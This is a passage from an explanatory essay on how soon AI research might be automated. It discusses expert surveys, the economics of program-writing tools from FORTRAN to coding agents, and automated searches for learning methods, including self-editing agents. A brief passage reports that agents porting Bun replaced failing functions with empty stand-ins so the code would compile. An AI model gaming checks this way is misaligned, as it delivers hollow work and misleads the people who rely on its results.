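These opinions fit the idea that AI research is close to AGI-complete. But the respondents were naming their own line of work, and the category covers many jobs besides AI research.

The dates are hard to take at face value because they are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. The date for every occupation (2116) therefore shouldn't be 69 years later than the date for every task (2047). The date for the mathematics problem has the same fault on a smaller scale, because solving one is a task, yet its date is three years later than the date for every task.

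The survey also asked when the job of AI researcher would become fully automatable. Any date after 2047 would be incoherent for the same reason. Machines would already outperform people at forming hypotheses, writing code, reading results and everything else a researcher does, yet people would still be better at the job made up of these activities.

No individual had to hold contradictory beliefs, since different respondents answered the questions about all tasks and all occupations. But the group assigned them at random, so their averages ought to agree, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it and offer several possibilities:

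- It may be a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer.
- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents who got the question about all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made them more cautious.
- Some people may have included physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or answered when employers would adopt the machines despite the instructions.

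Another possibility is that people hear "task" as something with clear instructions and a clear end, while an occupation also includes deciding what to do next. This would suit the view that AI research needs general intelligence, since the gap might then partly reflect the same judgment that separates new-paradigm research from routine research. The survey can't confirm this, and 69 years would be a very large gap for it to explain.

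Other details also suggest that the respondents had no stable forecast in mind. Half of them gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. Answers in the first format put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Among people who used the first format, the typical answer for when the job of AI researcher could be automated moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the answer for truck drivers hardly moved. People also skipped the question about when AI researchers' work could be automated more often than any other.

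Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the survey's questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. In his analysis, the median expert put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions avoids choosing the more convenient date, which many people who cite the survey do, but it doesn't remove the disagreement among experts. On the chance of automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of answers near zero and another near certainty.

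Many respondents also doubted that progress would speed up sharply once AI did the research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports their views on the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the 299 people who got this question, 47% thought the argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and the rest considered it likely.

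### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A more recent panel gives similar dates for a milestone that is less demanding in most respects, since it leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as that person. AI research is such an occupation, so this AGI could do most of an AI researcher's work.

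The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047 on the same condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' median date to the late 2050s, by a rough interpolation between the published figures.

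The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the two groups disagree by more than twenty years unless AGI comes very long after that researcher. Reed's missing data or a paradigm that stops producing progress could cause such a delay. The panel may also expect AI research to take much longer to automate. The published AGI dates can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because they don't include a separate date for automating AI research.

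The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to suspect that the experts underestimate progress in programming. It is much weaker evidence about the other occupations in their definition, where Reed expects the delay.

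## What software development shows about the cost of programs that write programs

Nobody knows how hard it would be to write software that builds AGI. But programmers have been writing programs that write programs since the 1950s, and some recorded how long this took and how much work it saved.

### The first FORTRAN compiler

In the early 1950s, most people programmed a computer by writing out its elementary instructions one at a time. The programmers at a computer center usually cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. John Backus, who then worked at IBM, calculates in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programming and debugging therefore made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. In late 1953 he proposed to IBM that the computer do much of this work. Programmers would write formulas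 in FORTRAN, a language close to algebra, and a program called a compiler would translate them into machine instructions.

Most programmers doubted that a machine could write efficient code. Earlier systems of this kind had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Backus feared that people would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so he considered designing the language easy compared with making the compiler produce efficient code. The simple way to find an entry in a table is to calculate its address from scratch, which takes a multiplication. A good programmer working through the table in even steps would instead add a constant to the previous address. The compiler had to recognize when this shortcut was safe. The number of cases grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the table, which was a major reason FORTRAN allowed only three.

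In late 1954 the FORTRAN team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. They kept giving that estimate until they finished the compiler in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) puts the total effort at 18 person-years, and *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) puts the compiler's length at about 25,000 instructions.

The FORTRAN team had hoped to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been, and came close. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers, found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as by hand. Users also reported that the programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones. These are IBM's figures, but customers who had been skeptical adopted the system quickly. By the fall of 1958, FORTRAN was producing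 more than half the instructions for the 66 machines equipped to use it, by Backus's estimate. The compiler also rearranged calculations in ways that Backus and his colleagues wouldn't have thought of as programmers, although whoever had written that part of the compiler could explain the result afterward.

### How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler is a program, so people can write one in the language it translates and then have it translate itself. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler, in 1954. Somebody first has to write a version in another language.

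Let $S$ be the text of a new compiler, written in its own language, and let $C_0$ be an older compiler for that language. Programmers run the text through three times:

$$C_1 = C_0(S), \qquad C_2 = C_1(S), \qquad C_3 = C_2(S).$$

If $S$ contains better methods for producing efficient code, then $C_1$ applies those methods to other programs but may itself run slowly, because the old compiler translated it. $C_2$ runs faster, because $C_1$ translated it using the better methods. But $C_1$ and $C_2$ are translations of the same text, so they give the same output for the same input. It follows that

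$$C_3 = C_2(S) = C_1(S) = C_2.$$

After the second pass nothing changes, however often the compiler translates itself. Compiler writers use this as a check, since a difference between $C_2$ and $C_3$ usually means that something is wrong. Somebody has to write a better $S$ to improve the compiler further, so a self-compiling compiler isn't an example of software improving itself. Clune's self-modifying coding agents are different because they edit their own source text, whereas people have to edit a compiler's.

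### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool costs $T$ to make, and each product costs $h$ by hand or $c$ with the tool, including the cost of running it. The saving on each product is $s = h - c$. For $n$ products, the tool is cheaper when

$$T + nc < nh, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad ns > T.$$

FORTRAN saved about three-quarters of the cost of hand coding. It took 18 person-years to build, so it made up for that effort once it had replaced $18 / 0.75 = 24$ person-years of hand coding. Divided among the roughly sixty computer centers using it, that was about five months of one programmer's time at each.

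A single job described by Backus and colleagues gives a similar result. A programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, so he saved about two and a half. At 250 working days a year, the 18 person-years spent building the compiler come to 4,500 days. Saving that much time would have taken 1,800 jobs of this size, or about thirty at each center. The team chose the example, and it leaves out debugging time.

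The saving was smaller for short programs that people ran only once. Backus and Heising (1964) recall in *FORTRAN* that compiling often took a significant part of total running time, especially for such programs.

Making a tool that other people can use also adds to $T$. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated as a rule of thumb that a general, tested and documented product costs at least three times as much as a program that only works for its author. He estimated that making a program fit into a larger system also triples its cost, so doing both costs nine times as much.

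Suppose a program takes 10 units of work to write by hand, while a reusable tool for making such programs takes 30 units to build and leaves 2 units of work on each program. These numbers are invented, except that the ratio of 30 to 10 is Brooks's factor of three.

| Number of programs | All by hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

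The tool saves money if it is used to produce at least four programs. If it cost nine times as much as one program instead of three, it would have to produce at least twelve. Brooks was comparing programs that do the same thing, and generating programs is a harder task than any one of those programs performs, so the real multiple could be higher.

### A product that people need to build only once

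AGI needs to be built only once, because its owners can copy the file. With $n = 1$, the tool has to save more work on its first use than it took to build, which requires $T < s$. Most programming tools wouldn't save that much if people used them to write only one ordinary program.

AGI is unlikely to be an ordinary program, though, and a tool can be worth building for one huge program as well as for many small ones. A single program that took more than 24 person-years to write by hand would have been enough to justify building FORTRAN. At the team's rate of about 1,400 instructions per person-year when writing the compiler, that is about 33,000 instructions, only a third longer than the compiler. If designing an AGI by hand would cost \$100 billion (an invented figure), a tool that removed 30% of the work would be worth making for anything under \$30 billion.

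For a builder, $c$ includes the computing power needed to run it, so a builder that is easy to write can still be a bad investment, like the one in the earlier example that nobody could afford to run.

Building a tool that will be used only once is also risky, because misjudging how long it will take or how much it will help could easily wipe out its benefit. The FORTRAN team took more than four times as long as they had told customers, and they claimed at first that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", when about a quarter of the cost remained. But FORTRAN had thousands of later jobs that could make up for the delay.

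The risk is smaller if the tool is useful before anyone has an AGI. If it saves $U$ on other projects by then, it is worth building when $T < s + U$. FORTRAN was useful in this way to early AI research. Backus reported in 1958 that people were using it to write a program that proved geometry theorems and another that played chess. Some of them thought the work would have been virtually impossible if they'd also had to handle the details of machine code.

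This gives an automated AI researcher an economic advantage over a search procedure that produces nothing useful until it finds an AGI. A half-finished automated researcher can write and test software, which AI companies need anyway and can also sell. The search procedure might be easier to write, but somebody would have to pay for it for its final result alone.

### The port of Bun

Coding agents change both sides of the rule. Training the underlying language model is very expensive, but the company that develops it can spread that cost over all its customers. For a particular project, $T$ shrinks to the work of preparing instructions, tests and supervision, and the project's team also pays to run the model.

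*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives detailed figures for one large project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, in a language called Zig. Memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes, so he wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. That meant translating 535,496 lines of code.

Sumner first spent about three hours with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, working out how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and had the model write a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. For each piece of code, one copy translated it, two more looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. At their fastest, the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. They then fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler and moved on to the failing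 tests. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the copies' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

After 11 days the new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks. At Anthropic's public prices the model's work would have cost around \$165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

If we assume an engineer costs \$250,000 a year, the port would have cost \$750,000 by hand. The agents' version cost about \$176,000, including Sumner's time, so the ratio is a little over four to one, almost the same as FORTRAN's. The saving in time was much larger, because the port took 11 days instead of a year.

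The comparison leaves out the eight weeks after the merge, when the team fixed 19 known regressions (things that had worked in the old version) and went through 11 rounds of security review. After those eight weeks, the new version was still a public preview. The estimate for doing the port by hand is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Still, Anthropic has used the port in its own coding product since June.

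The company has used the same method on other programs. Individual developers there ported ten code packages in one month, according to Anthropic, so the work of devising the method is already spread over several products.

Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. In such cases the saving $s$ overstates the benefit, because nobody would have done all the work by hand. But tools that reduce the work also lead people to attempt projects they would otherwise have ruled out, as the people who wrote the early chess and geometry programs did.

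### A compiler written by agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code. This cost just under \$20,000, or about one month of an engineer's time at the rate assumed above. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

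The agents did worst at making the compiler produce fast code, which Backus had considered the real challenge. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produces slower code than GCC, a standard free compiler, with its optimizations off. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Toward the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but couldn't fully do so.

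The experiment doesn't show that the work needed to write a compiler has fallen from 18 person-years to a month. Backus's team were inventing methods that later became standard, and the model had very likely learned from decades of writing about compilers. Carlini also helped the agents, spending most of his effort on their environment, especially the tests. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a program that compiled most of the files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. This let different agents look for different bugs.

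Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, was generally impressed by the code. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of software more important. If that is right, agents greatly reduce the part of $h$ that goes into carrying out a known plan, but reduce the part that goes into finding one by less.

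### What happens across a whole company

Two projects that Anthropic employees chose to test the company's newest models may not be typical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into the company's code.

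He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To allow for changes that affected everyone, they subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, kept rising with experience, and doubled after about nine months of use. The company as a whole came close to its target only in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the pull requests got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

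In the break-even rule, $s$ starts small and grows as people learn to use the tool, and $T$ includes the time they spend learning. The gain was also concentrated in newer code, with hardly any in old code.

Some of the saving was offset by extra work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Quality didn't visibly suffer, since the company had to undo or repair accepted changes no more often than before, but the study couldn't detect problems that take years to appear. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable case because it set no limits on AI use.

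Evidence about review elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

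Counts of code or pull requests also exaggerate the saving if much of the extra code never reaches users. He and colleagues call the number of pull requests only a proxy for productivity. Making a product also involves deciding what to make, checking it and getting people to use it, and a tool that speeds up only the coding doesn't reduce that work. Getting people to use the product may be easier for an AI company than for most, because its researchers can use a better training program the day it works, but they still have to decide what to try and check the results.

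### A compiler has an exact specification

FORTRAN programmers still had to describe the whole procedure and judge whether the answer would be useful. The compiler only translated their description, expanding each statement into an average of seven machine instructions. A tool that builds AGI would also have to discover the procedure, and nobody can give it a complete description of the AGI it should produce.

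Coding agents can work from looser instructions, but the two large projects also had an unusually clear goal. Bun's agents had the old program to copy and a test suite that didn't depend on the programming language. Carlini's agents had published tests and GCC. He warns that unless the tests are nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. Sumner saw this happen when he asked for code that compiled, and the agents put empty stand-ins in place of the functions that caused errors. He could spot this immediately because he knew what the functions were supposed to do.

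GCC helped Carlini find faults in the new compiler because its output could replace the new compiler's one file at a time. People are working examples of general intelligence, and developers can compare a machine's answers with a person's, but they can't replace part of an AI system with part of a person to find out which part is failing.

A builder may not need a specification as exact as a compiler's, since AlphaZero succeeded without any description of good play. But working out how to recognize success is still part of $T$, and for an AGI it could be a large part. Bun's developers had already done this work, because they wrote their tests before anyone thought of the port. A saving of four to one may therefore be too optimistic for a project that must first work out what to test.

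## What automated design of learning systems has achieved

An image classifier has a ready-made measure of success, its error rate on pictures it has never seen, so researchers could use software to search for designs for parts of such systems years before they had coding agents. It helps to check what people had decided before each search began, and how much computing the search used, because the results often sound as if a machine had replaced the designer.

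### Searching for network layouts

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le at Google trained a neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other neural networks. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers to connect to. The software then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the training pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 other pictures. The controller's reward was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes.

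The controller's weights $\theta$ then moved in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b),$$

where $a_t$ is the controller's choice at step $t$, $m$ is the number of networks in the batch and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Choices that went into a better-than-average network become more likely, and choices that went into a worse one become less likely.

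Not counting the connections between layers, 64 options per layer give a 15-layer network about $10^{27}$ possible layouts, and the controller tried 12,800 layouts. But Zoph and Le chose in advance to use convolutional layers, and they also set how the network would learn and how quickly the controller could add layers. Afterward, they tuned the best network's training settings.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar design, but the paper's table lists another hand-designed network, DenseNet-BC, at 3.46%. The search did better on language, where it found a new building block for networks that read text one word at a time. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by 3.6 points to 62.4. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search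 used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks, which is equivalent to between 46 and 61 years on a single chip.

The computing needed to search for a network layout fell quickly. In a method called weight sharing, all the candidate layouts use one set of weights, so the software doesn't have to train each layout from scratch. A whole search then takes about as much computing as training a single network.

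### The random-search test

Li and Talwalkar tested whether the sophisticated search methods found much better networks than random search did in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They generated network layouts at random, began training many of them and stopped the weak ones early. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network had an error rate of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On the language test, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. DARTS, a stronger method, did better than random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. When Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing to random search, it roughly matched DARTS on images and set a new record for automated search on the language test.

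Li and Talwalkar also had trouble reproducing published results. They examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none came with everything needed to repeat its results exactly. They couldn't reproduce the results for DARTS, or ENAS's language result even with the layout and code its developers had released. ENAS's developers later released new code and reported that it reproduced their result, but Li and Talwalkar hadn't checked this. Most of the papers reported only the best network, apparently from one run of the search, so luck may account for some of the reported gains.

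Random search can do this well when good designs are common. If a fraction $p$ of all layouts is good enough, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, were 1% (an invented figure), 300 tries would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. People had ruled out most bad designs when they decided which designs the software could choose from.

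### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this human help in *AutoML-Zero*. Their software wrote complete learning programs from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The list included no derivatives or ready-made network layers. Each program had three parts, all empty at the start: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. In every cycle, the software picked a few programs at random, copied the best one and randomly changed the copy, for example by adding an instruction or replacing a number. It then deleted the oldest program in the population.

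Good programs were extremely rare. Even after Real and colleagues made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations, about one random program in $10^7$ did better than the standard method on the simple task of fitting a linear relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task and had a larger advantage on harder ones. Random search found no good programs when the data wasn't linear.

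The project is best known for rediscovering backpropagation, the calculation that tells gradient descent how much each weight contributed to an error. The experiment's design made the search much easier. The software could use only operations found in two-layer neural networks, the length of each part matched a known solution, and the training data came from another two-layer network. But the software still had to find the learning code itself, because one program had to work on many tasks that each needed different weights.

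A second experiment dropped these restrictions. Each run used 10,000 processes and typically took five days, which would be about 137 years on a single processor core. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program was better at telling two kinds of picture apart than a hand-designed two-layer network. The best program got 84.06% right on the final test, compared with 82.22% for the network. This program normalized its gradients and added up its weights during training, and both methods resemble techniques people had already invented.

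Evolution also adapted the programs to the task. When training time was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time.

AutoML-Zero was still far behind the networks people were using. Zoph and Le's network got 96.35% right on the harder task of choosing among all ten classes, and AutoML-Zero's operations couldn't express convolution. Real and colleagues also had to go through a winning program's code by hand to find out what its numbers did before anyone could tune it for a new task.

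### One round of AlphaEvolve

Most random changes to a program make it worse or break it. AlphaEvolve gets its changes from language models instead, which greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used millions of suggestions from smaller language models to improve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions and can improve hundreds of lines.

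One use of AlphaEvolve was to speed up the training of Gemini, the Google language model that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which a chip has to do in blocks. The best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and other details. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

People prepared the search. They picked this rule as the thing to improve, decided that the score would be running time, and arranged for the software to collect realistic matrix shapes from Google's own users. Half of the shapes were for the search and half for the final test. AlphaEvolve then repeated four steps:

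1. **Propose.** The software takes an earlier version of the rule from its database, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with an edit.
2. **Run.** The software applies the edit and runs the new version on Google's chips.
3. **Score.** It measures the running time. AlphaEvolve can start with small tests, so that it doesn't waste time on versions that obviously fail.
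4. **Keep.** The new version goes into the database with its score. The database favors good programs but also preserves some variety, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

Editing this rule is unusually safe to automate because the rule only determines how to divide up the work of multiplication. A bad edit could make the multiplication slower but couldn't change its result.

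The final rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings, each of 1% of the remaining time.

The amount of human work saved is less certain. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says they replaced weeks. Either would be a large saving for that task.

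AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It made one version of the attention calculation in transformers 32% faster. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future chip, but other design software independently found the same improvement.

A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing fast temporary memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. Google DeepMind reported these successes itself and didn't say how many attempts failed.

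*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence from outside Google that the method works. It describes an open-source system of the same kind, which equaled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and fell short on the other four. CodeEvolve is a different program, and its developers compared it with reported scores instead of running AlphaEvolve themselves, so this isn't a strict replication.

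Deciding what to optimize can take much longer than optimizing it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Their goals often became clear only after they had seen early results. Most of this work was unnecessary for the block-size rule, because everyone already agreed on what a faster multiplication was.

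### A learning rule that people didn't write

In reinforcement learning, the program being trained, called an agent, follows a learning rule to adjust its weights and get more reward. Researchers have spent decades designing good rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how software found such a rule.

The rule has adjustable numbers of its own, $\eta$. An agent that learns with the rule ends up with weights $\theta_\eta$ and collects an average reward $J(\theta_\eta)$. The software looks for

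$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\theta_\eta)\bigr],$$

where the average is over many agents and environments. The agents learn with the current rule, the software changes the rule so that agents using it will collect more reward, and the process repeats.

The researchers chose the environments and rewards and gave the agents a general form: each has a policy, which determines its actions, and also makes predictions. According to the paper's abstract, the software discovered how to update both. In most hand-designed methods, the agent predicts how much reward it will eventually collect. Five years earlier, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had called it an open question whether software could find alternatives to basic concepts like this one. In the new work, the predictions came to contain information about large rewards coming soon and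 about how varied the agent's later choices would be.

The discovered rule, Disco57, did better than all earlier hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The online *Paper Notes* (2026) on the study give its score as 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that a human player gets 1. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, game benchmarks not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and performed even better.

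This is the best evidence so far that software can beat people at designing how a machine learns. Researchers had competed on the Atari games for years, so the hand-designed rules were hard to beat, and the results on other games make it unlikely that the rule works only because of some peculiarity of Atari. But games supply a reward automatically, and nobody has yet shown that a rule found this way would help a system learn law or medicine.

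### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing system from Clune's group, is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on programming problems instead.

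The system could change the prompts, tools and working procedures around a language model, but not the model itself. It started with a deliberately basic agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from its archive of agents, favoring those that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read the logs of its earlier tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to make a new agent. The system first tested each new agent on ten problems, and tested only the promising ones on larger sets. Any agent that could still edit code joined the archive.

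The agents solved these shares of the problems in two collections, SWE-bench and Polyglot:

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on it | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on it | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini in place of Claude | 23.0% | 33.0% |
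| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains mostly carried over to other models and tests, so the system had learned more than the answers to particular problems. However, some of the apparent gain came from choosing the winner on the same problems that guided the search. The score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot problems used for both, but only 16.5 points on the full collection.

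The changes let the best agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and try several solutions before asking a model to pick one. It did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced. On Polyglot it did much better than Aider, an agent that people had been improving for over a year with the help of that same test. It still fell short of the best commercial agents. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost of using the language model significant.

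*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to keep by scoring each one on its whole line of descendants. This makes sense because an agent that is good at solving problems may not be the best at producing better agents. Another later system, Live-SWE-Agent, makes itself new tools while working on a problem, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand.

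In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The Hyperagents that Clune's group built next can edit the procedure for making changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Gödel Agent, can too.

### Whether the gains come from the search

For network layouts, most of the credit belongs to the people who chose the options the software could search. Li and Talwalkar's results show this, because random choices from the same options did nearly as well as a sophisticated search. Real and colleagues also note that, within two years, better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics chips to one.

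In AutoML-Zero, by contrast, the search method mattered a great deal, but the search started from so little human knowledge that a huge amount of computing produced only a small classifier.

AlphaEvolve seems to avoid this trade-off, since it can write almost any program and still finds useful ones. But its language model was trained on an enormous amount of human code and mostly suggests edits that a programmer might try. In an example from the white paper, the model suggests standard changes to an image classifier, such as adding layers and switching to a version of gradient descent that its output describes as generally better. The knowledge that people once put into a list of allowed layers now comes from the model's training data.

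Evolution does add something to this knowledge. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems, making it start from the same program every time instead of building on its earlier successes, and the results were clearly worse on both. On one of the problems, using only a small language model also made the results worse. In similar tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress soon tapered off if the original agent made all the changes. It was also harder for the system to recover from a bad change when it kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

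It's harder to say how much the search method contributed to the learned reinforcement-learning rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that researchers had hardly compared the ways of discovering such rules. Research on these rules could have the same problem that Li and Talwalkar found in the search for neural-network layouts, where researchers hadn't properly tested complicated methods against simple ones.

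Search does account for part of the recent gains, but it is practical mainly because people have already supplied so much knowledge. The recent experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of builder Clune originally proposed, which starts from nothing.

### Whether any system has improved learning itself

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both improve what surrounds a learning system. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster without changing how Gemini learns. The chips do the same multiplication in different blocks, so the model should learn the same things from the same text, only sooner. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the software around a language model but not the model's weights.

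Other experiments did change the learning method. In its best-known mathematical result, AlphaEvolve started with a standard gradient-descent program for finding ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the program's starting values, its way of updating them and its measure of error. The new program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. But the program was an optimization method for one kind of mathematical problem, and Novikov and colleagues found that adding some of their own ideas to the starting program sometimes helped.

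Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design learning methods for games such as poker, in which players can't see all the information. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it discovered a variant of regret minimization that beat the best existing methods. In regret minimization, a program plays repeatedly and shifts toward the moves that would have given it better results. The new variant adjusts the weight it gives to past regrets according to how much they fluctuate.

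Together with the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered, this shows that software has found better learning methods for games than the ones people designed.

None of these systems has yet discovered a better way for its own language model to learn. People designed the procedure that found the Disco57 rule, and finding the rule didn't improve that procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit any code, so in principle it could rewrite the training program of its language model. Zhang and colleagues left this for later work, partly because training such models takes so much computing power.

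## How well AI systems now do AI research

AI researchers spend most of their working day writing code, running experiments and reading the results, so a language model could take over much of their work without first discovering a better way to learn. AI companies, which sell the models, publish most of the figures on how much of this work their models now do.

### How much of the code AI writes

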